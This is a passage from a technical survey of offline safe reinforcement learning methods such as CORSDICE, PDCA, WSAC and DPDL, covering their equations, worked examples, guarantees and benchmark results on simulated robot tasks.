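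That comparison is inconclusive, because deleting records with the policy ratio also cuts trajectories into fragments, and the values at the cuts are easy to overestimate. A single pass with the density ratio, before any deletion, scored 73.2. SQL, which is closely related to SemiDICE and learns a policy ratio, averages 83.2 in the same paper. So the gain seems to come from the repeated filtering, and cloning with the policy ratio looks reasonable on an unfiltered data set.

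### CORSDICE's second program

CORSDICE keeps SemiDICE for learning the policy and computes the missing state ratio $w(s)=d^\pi(s)/d^D(s)$ separately. The policy ratio is held fixed in this step, and the state ratio solves

$$\max_{w(s)\ge0}\ -\mathbb E_{s\sim d^D}[f(w(s))]$$

subject to

$$w(s')\,d^D(s')=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s)\,w(a\mid s)\,d^D(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.$$

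There is one equation and one unknown per state, so the constraints alone determine the answer. In the two-state example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the policy's shares of time in the two states. The equations are $x_1=0.01+0.99x_2$ and $x_2=0.99x_1$, with the solution $x_1=0.503$ and $x_2=0.497$. Dividing by the data shares gives state ratios of 0.627 and 2.51. The objective serves only to make the problem convex, so that its dual is a stable minimization over one function $\mu(s)$:

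$$\min_\mu\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{p_0}[\mu(s_0)]+\mathbb E_{s\sim d^D}\Big[f_0^*\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\beta,\,s'}\big[w(a\mid s)\,(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The state ratio is $\max\{0,(f')^{-1}(\cdot)\}$ of the inner average.

With continuous states, a log usually has one action and one next state for each state, so a naive implementation would replace the inner average with a single sample. COptiDICE has the same problem when transitions are random, but here the sampled action also adds error, even when transitions are deterministic. At the correct $\mu$ for the two-state example, with the quadratic $f$, the inner average in state 1 is $-0.373$, which gives the ratio 0.627. The single-sample version would compute $4\times(-0.373)$ for a record that enters state 2 and 0 for a record that stays in state 1, giving ratios of 0 and 1. Every record that enters state 2 would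 then have zero weight, and the flow into that state would vanish.

The remedy is an auxiliary network $A(s)$ that learns the inner average by ordinary regression:

$$\min_A\ \mathbb E_D\big[(A(s)-w(a\mid s)(\gamma\mu(s')-\mu(s)))^2\big].$$

The update of $\mu$ then uses the slope of $f_0^*$ at $A(s)$ instead of at a single sample. Proposition 5.1 shows that the optimal $\mu$ is unchanged if $A$ is exact.

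Each training step of CORSDICE first updates $\nu$ and $Q$ for the penalized reward $r-\lambda c$, then $A$ and $\mu$ for the resulting policy ratio $w(a\mid s)$. The product of the state ratio $w(s)$ and the policy ratio gives the cost estimate $\mathbb E_D[w(s)\,w(a\mid s)\,c(s,a)]$, which is used to update $\lambda$. Finally, the policy is trained by behavior cloning weighted by the policy ratio alone, so it still learns from every recorded state.

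### Tests of the estimate and of the policies

To test the repair, Kim and colleagues trained SemiDICE policies on three robots and compared the estimated discounted return with the measured one. The table gives the root-mean-square errors alongside those of DualDICE and IHOPE. IHOPE recovers the state ratio by training two networks against each other.

| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
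|---|---|---|---|
| Policy ratio alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Both ratios (CORSDICE) | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The state ratio reduced the error by a factor of 3 to 12, and the improvement held for three values of $\alpha$. The test covered only returns, and a cost estimate that depends on a few rare violations may be less accurate.

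The main experiment was the same 38-task comparison from which the earlier scores for COptiDICE and cloning come.

| Method | Tasks within limit | SafetyGymnasium reward | Bullet reward | MetaDrive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, safe data | 30 of 38 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 6 of 38 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 19 of 38 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| COptiDICE | 12 of 38 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
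| CORSDICE | 38 of 38 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

CORSDICE was the only method with an average cost under the limit on every task, and it had a higher reward than safe cloning in all three suites. The higher rewards in the table came from methods that exceeded the limit. CORSDICE's cost also fell as the limit tightened, whereas some baselines' costs rose.

The evaluation protocol makes the 38 of 38 result look more reliable than it is. Kim and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ by random search and reported the highest-reward agent among those that were safe when tested. They did the same for the baselines, so the ranking is fair, but a user who has only logged data cannot select agents this way. If each of five values of $\alpha$ had an independent 50% chance of meeting the limit, at least one would meet it 97% of the time. The reported costs are also averages over three limits, so a normalized cost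 of 0.99 is possible even if the agent exceeded one of them.

A second version, D-CORSDICE, uses the policy ratio to steer a diffusion model of the recorded actions. On 26 tasks with a single tighter cost limit, only D-CORSDICE and FISOR stayed within the limit on every task. D-CORSDICE earned more reward than FISOR in the Bullet suite (0.47 against 0.39) and MetaDrive (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same in SafetyGymnasium. At each step, D-CORSDICE can sample up to 128 actions and take the one with the highest $Q$. When it does, the deployed policy is greedier than the policy whose cost the algorithm estimated.

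Such counts depend heavily on the test settings. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), COptiDICE was safe on only 2 tasks, FISOR on 27, and the paper's own diffusion method on 36. The listed baselines do not include CORSDICE.

### What is proved

The three propositions describe exact optima. Together they imply that CORSDICE's estimate equals the true cost of the reweighted behavior policy, given unlimited data, perfect function fitting and fully converged inner problems. Kim and colleagues give no bound for a finite data set and no theorem about the cost of the policy that CORSDICE returns. Weighted cloning adds further error, because the returned policy can differ from the reweighted behavior policy. CORSDICE also compares the cost limit with a plain estimate, not with an upper bound as COptiDICE does.

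Whether CORSDICE converges is also an open question. COptiDICE's exact problem is a single convex minimization, whereas CORSDICE alternates between several coupled minimizations. Its $\nu$ and $Q$ updates are again a chain of regressions on the algorithm's own estimates, and Mao and colleagues point out that semi-gradient updates can diverge where full-gradient updates converge. Even at a stable point, the cost estimate may be correct while the reward falls short of the constrained optimum because of the double penalty.

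Estimating the state ratio also requires the log to contain transitions out of every state the learned policy reaches. If the policy leads to a state without them, for instance because recording stopped there, the flow equations have no solution. OptiDICE can give zero weight to the actions that lead there, but the second program takes the policy as fixed. This requirement applies to every policy produced during training.

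Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid estimating the cost of each policy offline. They combine an ordinary offline algorithm with an online optimizer that handles the trade-off between reward and cost. They prove that this method is approximately optimal if the offline algorithm is approximately optimal and the online optimizer has no regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice.

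## Pessimistic critics in primal-dual algorithms: PDCA and WSAC

Neither COptiDICE nor CORSDICE has a theorem that bounds the true cost of the policy it returns. CBPL has one, but its proof requires Bellman completeness and data that cover every sequence of policies. The Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm (PDCA) of Hong and colleagues keeps CBPL's game between a policy and a cost multiplier but replaces the fitted Q regressions with pessimistic critics. WSAC, a later method, also uses pessimistic critics but drops the multiplier game.

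### Critics that compare a policy with the data

In round $k$, PDCA has a policy $\pi_k$ and fits one critic for the reward and one for each cost. It uses two quantities. The weighted Bellman error of a function $f$ is

$$\mathcal E_D(\pi,f;U)=\max_{w\in W}\Big|\,\mathbb E_D\big[w(s,a)\,\big(f(s,a)-U(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]\Big|,$$

where $U$ is the reward or a cost, $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$, and $W$ is a class of non-negative weight functions. For the true value function, the difference in the inner brackets averages zero at every state-action pair, so the weighted average is zero for any weights. If $W$ contains the density ratio of some policy, a small weighted error also means a small average error over the pairs that this policy visits.

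Averaging the errors before taking the absolute value lets chance outcomes cancel. Squaring each error first prevents this, as Zanette (2022) explains in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* With one recorded next state per state-action pair, the expected squared error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target, so even with infinite data the minimizer can be a wrong function whose targets vary less.

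The advantage term measures how much better $f$ rates the policy's actions than the recorded ones:

$$A_D(\pi,f)=\mathbb E_D\big[f(s,\pi)-f(s,a)\big].$$

PDCA's reward critic $f_k$ and cost critic $g_k$ solve

$$\min_{f\in F}\;2\,\mathcal E_D(\pi_k,f;r)+A_D(\pi_k,f),\qquad \min_{g\in F}\;2\,\mathcal E_D(\pi_k,g;c)-A_D(\pi_k,g).$$

Of all functions that roughly fit the data, the reward critic is the one that makes the policy look worst compared with the recorded actions, and the cost critic is the one that makes it look most expensive. An unrecorded action that the policy takes therefore gets a low reward and a high cost. The pessimism is relative, however. If the policy takes a poorly covered action less often than the behavior policy did, the reward critic errs upward on that action, which pulls the policy back toward the data. (The printed Algorithm 1 has a plus sign in the cost critic,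 which would make unrecorded actions look cheap. The paper's equation (3), its proof and its practical version all have the minus sign.)

The policy then takes a small step toward actions with a high score $f_k+\sum_i\lambda_i(\tau_i-g_k^i)$. The proof holds for any no-regret method, such as multiplying each action's probability by $e^{\eta\cdot\text{score}}$ and renormalizing. The multipliers can change abruptly, because PDCA estimates the costs of $\pi_k$ by a separate off-policy evaluation and puts the whole budget $B$ on the most violated limit, or sets all multipliers to zero if the estimated costs are within every limit. In CBPL, the multipliers take small steps and the policy can change abruptly. PDCA returns the uniform mixture of all its policies.

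### PDCA on the three-action example

In the three-action example, let the function class contain every table with entries between 0 and 1, and let $W$ contain all weights up to 2. Misfitting A or B then increases the critics' Bellman error more than it improves the advantage term, so both actions keep their correct values. The data do not constrain C, so the critics assign it reward 0 and cost 1. Its score is lower than A's by $0.4+0.9\lambda$ and lower than B's by $0.8+0.5\lambda$. At every multiplier, C therefore ranks last, whereas CBPL preferred it.

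The separate evaluation lacks this protection, so its value for C is arbitrary. Suppose it is 0.1, as in the fitted table. Always taking A leaves a margin of $\varphi=0.2$ under the limit of 0.3, so the theorem sets $B=1+1/\varphi=6$. Starting from the uniform policy with $\eta=1$, PDCA runs as follows.

| Round | Share of C | Estimated cost | True cost | Multiplier chosen | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
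| 1 | 33% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.34 | 0.44 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier becomes correct after two rounds, because the critics push C out of the policy and the evaluation error shrinks with C's share. From then on, the multiplier is 6 in one round out of six and 0 in the others, so it averages 1, which is the correct value. The jumps make the mixture a little too cautious. With $\eta=1$, it takes B only 37% of the time in the long run. With $\eta=0.1$, it takes B 48.5% of the time, for a reward of 0.594 and a cost of 0.294.

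PDCA's theorem gives no guarantee for this run, because the density ratio of the uniform policy is infinite. The recovery also depends on the problem being simple. The no-regret step has a guarantee only in the states that the comparison policy visits, so in a longer problem the proof does not rule out the intermediate policies spending time in other states, where the evaluation may be wrong.

### From two regrets to a guarantee

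The choice of critics comes from an identity that compares any policy $\pi$ with the current one. For every function $f$, with exact averages over the data distribution and with $\mathcal T$ for the Bellman update under $\pi_k$,

$$(1-\gamma)\big(J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\big)=\mathbb E_D[f-\mathcal Tf]+\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal Tf-f]+\mathbb E_\pi[f(s,\pi)-f(s,\pi_k)]+A(\pi_k,f)-A(\pi_k,Q^{\pi_k}).$$

The first two terms are each at most $\mathcal E(\pi_k,f;r)$, provided that $W$ contains the constant weight 1 and the density ratio of $\pi$. Everything except the third term is therefore at most

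$$2\,\mathcal E(\pi_k,f;r)+A(\pi_k,f)-A(\pi_k,Q^{\pi_k}).$$

The critic minimizes the sum of the first two of these. The true value function $Q^{\pi_k}$ belongs to $F$ and has zero weighted error, so the minimum is at most $A(\pi_k,Q^{\pi_k})$ and the whole expression is at most zero. The factor 2 in the critics comes from this step. Only the third term remains, and the no-regret step makes its average vanish. For costs the signs flip, so the plus in front of $A$ becomes a minus.

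The multiplier player responds after it has seen the policy, so with perfect cost estimates it would have no regret at all. With imperfect ones, its regret is at most $B$ times the average evaluation error. Adding the two regrets gives a near saddle point. For the average policy $\bar\pi$, the average multiplier $\bar\lambda$, a small error $\xi$ and every multiplier $\lambda$ within the budget,

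$$L(\pi^*,\bar\lambda)\le L(\bar\pi,\lambda)+\xi.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ shows that $\bar\pi$ has a return of at least $J_r(\pi^*)-\xi$, because $\pi^*$ meets the limits. To bound the violation, let $v$ be the largest amount by which $\bar\pi$ exceeds any limit. Setting that limit's multiplier to $B$ and the others to zero gives $J_r(\pi^*)\le J_r(\bar\pi)-Bv+\xi$. By Slater's condition, a policy that exceeds the limits by at most $v$ can have a return at most $v/\varphi$ higher than that of $\pi^*$. Combining these bounds gives $(B-1/\varphi)\,v\le\xi$, so the violation is at most $\xi$ when $B=1+1/\varphi$.

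### The three theorems

Theorem 1 of Hong and colleagues assumes that $F$ contains the true reward and cost functions of every policy in the class, that Slater's condition holds with a known margin $\varphi$, and that $W$ contains the density ratio of an optimal policy. It also assumes full coverage, in the form of a bound $C_2$ on the root-mean-square density ratio of every policy in the class. Then $\bar\pi$ is within order $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward and of every limit, with probability $1-\delta$, if the number of records is at least of order

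$$\frac{C_2^2\,\log(m\,|F|\,|\Pi|\,|W|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varphi^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

CBPL's data requirement grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^{10}$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ PDCA needs fewer records by a factor of $10^{12}$, before constants. PDCA's coverage condition is also weaker, because it considers one policy at a time and uses the root-mean-square ratio instead of the largest. For example, if a policy spends 1% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, the largest ratio is 100 but the root-mean-square ratio is about 1.4. But PDCA's bound contains $1/\varphi^2$, so a margin ten times smaller requires 100 times as many records.

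The formula leaves out a term that comes from a second part of the proof's error bound. This part depends on the largest weight $C_\infty$ in $W$, and making it small takes about $C_\infty\log(\cdot)/((1-\gamma)^2\varphi\epsilon)$ records. That number is negligible for small $\epsilon$, but it can dominate when the largest ratio is far bigger than the average one.

A variant (Theorem 3) removes the violation. If PDCA runs with the limit tightened to $\tau-\varphi\epsilon$ and the budget raised to $5/\varphi$, then $J_c(\bar\pi)\le\tau$. The amount of data needed has the same order, and the loss of reward is the same. In the three-action example with $\epsilon=0.05$, the limit drops from 0.30 to 0.29 and the best reward from 0.60 to 0.59. This variant requires the further assumption that $W$ also contains the density ratio of a policy that is optimal for a considerably tighter limit. The guarantee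 covers only the mixture's expected cost.

If $W$ does not contain an optimal policy's density ratio, or no margin is known, Theorem 2 compares $\bar\pi$ with any policy that meets the limits and whose density ratio is in $W$. Without a margin, the only way to force the violation down to $\epsilon$ is to use a budget of $1/((1-\gamma)\epsilon)$. That budget multiplies every estimation error, so the data requirement grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, and its horizon factor rises from $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ to $1/(1-\gamma)^6$.

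### What the cost evaluation assumes

PDCA's critics do not need Bellman completeness, but the whole algorithm may still need a similar assumption, depending on how its separate evaluation step is done. Theorem 1 treats this step as an oracle that is assumed to estimate the cost of any covered policy with an error of order $\frac{C_2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\log(|F|/\delta)/n}$, given only that $F$ contains the policy's true value function.

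No algorithm can do this for every problem. Foster and colleagues note that their lower bound extends to policy evaluation, and Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger version in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*. Their hard problems have two actions, a log of complete trajectories from a single behavior policy, and a concentrability coefficient that grows only polynomially with the horizon, yet the number of records needed to evaluate one policy still grows exponentially. This happens because a small class $F$ may assign equal values to many states. A learner that sees each state only once cannot tell those states apart, so it can do no better than merge them. The data must then cover the policy in the merged problem, where the policy's density ratio may be exponentially larger.

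Hong and colleagues cite Zanette's analysis as an example of an oracle. It replaces completeness with a measure of how incomplete the class is. Zanette studies the loss

$$\|f-\mathcal Tf\|^2-\min_{g\in F}\|g-\mathcal Tf\|^2,$$

whose second term cancels the variance that spoils the ordinary squared error. It also hides part of the Bellman error, namely whatever no function in the class can express. If that hidden part is at most a share $\beta$ of the error's size, the loss still detects the rest, and estimation errors grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$.

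The two-state example in which fitted Q evaluation diverges shows the benefit of this. The functions have value $w$ in state 1 and $2w$ in state 2, and $\gamma=0.95$. Up to a common factor, the squared Bellman error is $0.82w^2$ and the hidden part is $0.72w^2$. The difference is smallest at $w=0$, the correct answer. Since only 12% of the squared error is visible, the amplification factor is about 2.9. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the factor grows without bound, consistent with the impossibility results.

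PDCA's practical version instead builds the oracle by minimizing only the weighted Bellman error. This works if $W$ contains the density ratio of every policy that the algorithm evaluates, a much stronger requirement than containing the ratio of one optimal policy. Ko and colleagues list PDCA as needing both the value function and the density ratio of every policy. PDCA therefore avoids the completeness assumption that CBPL makes, but it needs another assumption about every intermediate policy, and the data still have to cover all of those policies.

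### PDCA in practice

For the experiments, Hong and colleagues let $W$ be the set of all weights between 0 and a constant $C_\infty$. The maximum over weights is then $C_\infty$ times the larger of the average positive part and the average negative part of the errors $f(s,a)-U-\gamma f(s',\pi)$ over the records. This avoids an inner optimization, but it in effect gives each record its own weight, so chance outcomes no longer cancel. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data, and one leads to a crash 10% of the time and the other 90%. The correct expected costs, 0.1 and 0.9, give a maximum of $0.09\,C_\infty$, while the values 0 and 1 give only $0.05\,C_\infty$. Minimizing this maximum would therefore favor a critic that treats the 10% risk as no risk. This matters less in simulators with deterministic physics.

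The neural version departs further from the theory. It computes the weighted error on small batches, replaces the no-regret step with a gradient step on a policy network, and evaluates costs with a third network that has no pessimism and no coverage guarantee. Nothing limits this network's error on actions missing from the data, and that error determines when the multiplier jumps.

The first test used random CMDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and $\gamma=0.8$, with data collected by a mixture of the uniform and optimal policies. Over 10 repetitions per data set size, PDCA did better than CBPL and about as well as COptiDICE. The uniform policy gives the data full coverage, so this setting suits both CBPL's theorem and PDCA's.

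Hong and colleagues then compared PDCA with COptiDICE on the four control tasks from the COptiDICE paper, using 3,000 new trajectories per task from online agents trained with three different cost penalties. PDCA beat COptiDICE on the cart and pole. The two performed comparably on the humanoid and the two-legged walker, though PDCA needed more iterations on the walker. On the four-legged robot, their rewards were similar, but COptiDICE tended to exceed the cost limit.

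The third test used five tasks from the Bullet suite, with data from the 2023 benchmark, three cost limits and three seeds. Each entry gives normalized reward and normalized cost.

| Task | PDCA | COptiDICE | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 0.22 / 3.53 | 0.17 / 5.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| AntRun | 0.28 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.94 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| BallCircle | 0.63 / 2.29 | 0.70 / 2.61 | 0.64 / 0.76 |
| BallRun | 0.55 / 3.38 | 0.59 / 3.52 | 0.22 / 1.27 |
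| CarCircle | 0.22 / 2.42 | 0.49 / 3.14 | 0.71 / 0.33 |

PDCA's cost was between 2.3 and 3.5 times the limit on four of the five tasks, far from the theorem's near-feasibility. Hong and colleagues write that neither CPQ nor COptiDICE generally beats PDCA on reward and cost together, but CPQ did so on BallCircle and CarCircle. The constrained decision transformer (CDT), a sequence model that takes target values for reward and cost as inputs, beat PDCA on both measures on four tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that CDT benefits from remembering the episode's history, but they do not explain PDCA's high costs. The unprotected evaluation network is a plausible cause, because an underestimated cost keeps the multiplier at zero, but no experiment isolates its effect.

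### WSAC: a penalty relative to a reference policy

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that PDCA's full coverage requires data on every dangerous action, which nobody would want to collect. They trace the requirement to the multiplier updates and cite a result by Cui and Du that coverage of a single policy is not enough to solve offline two-player games. From this they conjecture that no primal-dual method can do with less. (The later algorithm of Ko and colleagues plays a primal-dual game over density ratios and needs coverage of one optimal policy only, so the conjecture does not hold in general.)

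Their method, weighted safe actor-critic (WSAC), fixes $\lambda$ in advance and changes the objective. In its idealized form, with exact averages over the data, it solves

$$\max_\pi\;A(\pi,f_r)-\lambda\,\big\{A(\pi,f_c)\big\}_+,$$

where $\{x\}_+=\max\{x,0\}$ and the critics are adversarial, as in PDCA:

$$f_r=\arg\min_f\;A(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f;r),\qquad f_c=\arg\min_f\;-\lambda A(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal E(\pi,f;c).$$

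WSAC's penalty applies only if the cost critic estimates a higher cost for the policy than for the recorded behavior. A policy with a lower estimated cost gets no bonus. Because WSAC doesn't need to raise or lower a multiplier, it never needs the absolute cost of an intermediate policy.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with infinite data and realizable value functions, the solution earns at least as much reward as the behavior policy for every $\beta\ge0$ and $\lambda>0$. If cost is averaged per step and a safe policy has a cost of at most zero, the solution's violation exceeds the behavior policy's by at most $1/\lambda$. The proof compares the solution with the behavior policy, whose advantage term is zero for any critics.

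The objective does not include the cost limit. In the three-action example, the behavior policy has reward 0.56 and cost 0.26. For any $\lambda$ above 1, the best choice is to keep the behavior policy's action proportions, because choosing B more often adds equal amounts of reward and cost. With the limit at 0.30, the method leaves 0.04 unused and earns a reward of 0.56 instead of 0.60. If the limit were 0.15, the method would return the same policy, and the theorem would still hold even though the policy's cost exceeds the limit.

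### Improvement over a reference policy

The implementable algorithm takes any reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the user can query in every state. In each round, the no-regret step uses the score

$$f_r^k(s,a)-\lambda\,\big\{f_c^k(s,a)-f_c^k(s,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}_+ .$$

The main result, Theorem 5.2, assumes that $F$ and its counterpart for costs approximately contain every policy's value functions, up to an error $\epsilon_1$, and that $W$ contains the reference policy's density ratio. Write $C_2$ for the bound on the root-mean-square size of the weights in $W$, $V=1/(1-\gamma)$ and $B_w$ for the largest weight. With $\beta=2$ and $N$ records, the returned mixture $\bar\pi$ satisfies

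$$J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_r(\bar\pi)\le O\big(\epsilon_N+C_2\sqrt{\epsilon_1}\big)+\epsilon_{\text{opt}},\qquad J_c(\bar\pi)-J_c(\pi_{\text{ref}})\le O\big(\epsilon_N+C_2\sqrt{\epsilon_1}\big)+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{V}{\lambda},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the regret of the policy step and

$$\epsilon_N=V\,C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(|F||\Pi||W|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{V\,B_w\log(|F||\Pi||W|/\delta)}{N}.$$

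The error falls as $1/\sqrt N$, and the data need to cover only the reference policy. If the reference is an optimal policy within the cost limit, the theorem guarantees near-optimality, but a user who could query that policy would have little need to learn one. The practical choice is the behavior policy, which the data always cover because its density ratio is 1 everywhere. For this case, Wei and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for a wide range of $\beta$ (Theorem 5.6) and call the property safe robust policy improvement.

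The theorem guarantees only that the returned policy is as safe as the reference, so if the reference is unsafe, the returned policy may be equally unsafe.

Two steps in the proof need repair. The first is Wei and colleagues' claim that the reference policy incurs no penalty when compared with itself. This is true if the reference policy is deterministic, but the algorithm penalizes each action separately, so a randomized reference policy is penalized whenever it draws an action whose cost exceeds the policy's average. Suppose the reference is the behavior policy of the three-action example, with exact critics for A and B and $\lambda=5$. A scores 0.4, and B scores $0.8-5\times(0.5-0.26)=-0.4$. The algorithm converges to A alone, with a reward of 0.4, while the theorem guarantees at least 0.56 in the limit. More data would not close the gap. Behavior policies are usually randomized, so the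 problem affects the case the method was designed for. The problem disappears if the score is $f_r^k-\lambda f_c^k$ in states where the current policy's average cost exceeds the reference's, and $f_r^k$ alone in all other states.

The other step concerns the weight $\beta$. Wei and colleagues prove the reward bound and say that the cost bound follows by a similar argument. Repeating the argument leaves the cost critic's weighted Bellman error multiplied by $2-\beta/\lambda$, a term that can be dropped only if $\beta\ge2\lambda$. With $\beta=2$, this requires $\lambda\le1$, but the term $V/\lambda$ is small only for large $\lambda$. Using a weight of $2\lambda$ in the cost critic and 2 in the reward critic solves this and makes the two critics the same as PDCA's.

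Even after both repairs, the cost bound is too loose to be useful at realistic settings. With $\gamma=0.99$, $V/\lambda$ is at least 5 for the values of $\lambda$ that Wei and colleagues used, which go up to 20, while two policies' average costs can differ by at most 2. A bound of 0.01 would require $\lambda=10{,}000$.

### WSAC's experiments

Wei and colleagues first tested WSAC on small tabular problems with a cost limit of 0.1, where the behavior policy mixed an optimal policy with a random one. WSAC improved on the behavior policy and stayed safe for all mixtures, including unsafe ones. They then removed parts of the method one at a time, with 10 repetitions each. Without the weighted Bellman error, the cost rose from 0.014 to 0.323 and the reward fell from 0.788 to 0.684. Removing the one-sided penalty, which Wei and colleagues credit with higher rewards, left both numbers unchanged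 to three decimals.

Wei and colleagues tested the neural version on four benchmark tasks. Two are the circling tasks above, BallCircle and CarCircle. In the other two, PointButton and PointPush, a simulated robot presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards. The entries are again normalized reward and normalized cost, averaged over three limits and three seeds.

| Task | Cloning, all data | Cloning, safe data | CPQ | CDT | WSAC |
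|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.74 / 4.71 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 1.07 | 0.74 / 0.51 |
| CarCircle | 0.58 / 3.74 | 0.50 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.55 |
| PointButton | 0.27 / 2.02 | 0.16 / 1.10 | 0.58 / 4.30 | 0.46 / 1.57 | 0.11 / 0.55 |
| PointPush | 0.18 / 0.91 | 0.11 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 1.04 | 0.21 / 0.65 | 0.07 / 0.61 |

WSAC was the only method in the comparison with an average cost under the limit on all four tasks. It earned the highest reward of any safe method on BallCircle and was the only safe method on PointButton. On PointPush it earned the lowest reward of the safe methods, and on CarCircle CPQ and CDT were also safe and earned more. Its results on the two circling tasks were far better than PDCA's with the same data and limits.

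The theorem cannot explain this safety. A policy cloned from all the data approximates the behavior policy, and its cost was 4.7 times the limit on BallCircle and 3.7 times on CarCircle, so a guarantee of being no less safe than the behavior policy would allow large violations. The low costs must come from the settings of the practical version, which include an extra constant, between 28 and 32, that inflates the cost estimates in the policy update. The weights of the two critics also differ from task to task. Wei and colleagues do not report how WSAC performs without the extra constant.

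The practical version also replaces the weighted Bellman error with the ordinary squared error $(f(s,a)-U-\gamma f(s',\pi))^2$, which brings back the variance problem that Zanette describes. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of two final states, with costs of 1 and 0, and ignore discounting. If the algorithm minimizes the squared error over all three values, it settles at 0.75 and 0.25 for the final states, although the data show their costs without noise. Holding the target fixed during each update avoids this but turns the method into fitted Q evaluation, which needs Bellman completeness. Wei and colleagues present not needing that assumption as an advantage of the weighted error, but the code that produced the results lacks this advantage.

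### Why neither method is oracle-efficient

These replacements all arise because nobody knows how to compute the critics in the theorems for rich function classes. Ko and colleagues call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it needs only a polynomial number of elementary operations and calls to a few standard routines. The routines are linear minimization over a function class, no-regret linear optimization and no-regret policy optimization. PDCA and WSAC are not oracle-efficient because, for every new policy, each critic minimizes over $F$ a quantity that is itself a maximum over $W$. PDCA also calls the evaluation oracle in every round.

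WSAC avoids PDCA's evaluation oracle and multiplier updates, and Wei and colleagues describe it as computationally efficient, but it must still solve a nested problem. When $F$ and $W$ are convex, the problem is linear in each of the two functions separately, so standard methods for convex games can solve it with an inner loop in each round. This does not cover neural networks, which do not form convex classes. Letting $W$ contain all bounded weights removes the inner maximization, as in PDCA's experiments, but then the complexity of $W$ in the sample bound grows with the number of state-action pairs, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for large problems.

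## Linear-programming methods that need coverage of one good policy

PDCA needs data that cover every policy it produces, and WSAC guarantees only that its policy is no worse than a reference policy. A linear program over occupancy measures can avoid both limitations. The learner adjusts weights on the recorded state-action pairs, so it never has to predict the cost of a policy that visits pairs outside the data. COptiDICE works this way. From 2022 onwards, several papers proved guarantees for the returned policy, first for small tabular problems and then for larger ones, assuming that the data cover one optimal policy that satisfies the cost limits.

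### Weights on records instead of costs of policies

Any rule for setting the cost multiplier compares a current cost with the limit. PDCA uses $J_c(\pi_k)$, which the data may not determine, while the linear program uses $\mathbb E_D[w(s,a)\,c(s,a)]$, a weighted average of recorded costs. For any weights between 0 and 5 and costs between 0 and 1, the standard error of this average over 10,000 records is at most 0.025.

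Arbitrary weights need not correspond to any policy. The Bellman flow constraint excludes those that don't, and its multipliers also depend only on recorded transitions. During the optimization, the weights can violate this constraint, and their weighted cost is then not the cost of any policy. This does not invalidate the proofs, which rely only on averages over all rounds.

The only coverage requirement is that the allowed weights include the density ratio of an optimal policy. In the three-action example, the best policy has ratios of 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, so a bound of 1.25 on the weights is enough. Every policy that uses C has an infinite ratio, but this no longer matters.

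### The tabular result

Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, proved the first sharp result of this kind, for problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $I$ cost limits. Their algorithm, DPDL, needs on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{SA,\;S+I\}\;C^*}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

records, up to logarithms, to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward with no constraint violation. $C^*$ is essentially the concentrability coefficient of an optimal policy. They also proved that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than this number times $(1-\gamma)$, up to constants, so only one factor of the horizon remains open.

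The factor $S+I$ appears because the linear program has $S$ flow equations and $I$ cost limits, so some optimal solution has at most $S+I$ positive entries. The three-action example has one state and one limit, and its optimum uses two actions. With 50 states, four actions and one limit, the factor is 51, compared with 200 state-action pairs. Without the limit it would be 50, so one cost limit makes the problem only slightly harder.

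DPDL uses this sparsity through what Chen and colleagues call deviation control, which caps each density ratio at a number $\psi\ge C^*$ and the sum of all the ratios at $\psi\min\{SA,S+I\}$. Each step draws one record and slightly adjusts the weights, the flow multipliers and the cost multipliers. The caps keep rare records from making these steps too noisy. The data distribution is unknown, so DPDL estimates it by counting records and replaces very small counts with a fixed floor. An action without records, such as C, then has a weight of at most that floor times $\psi$.

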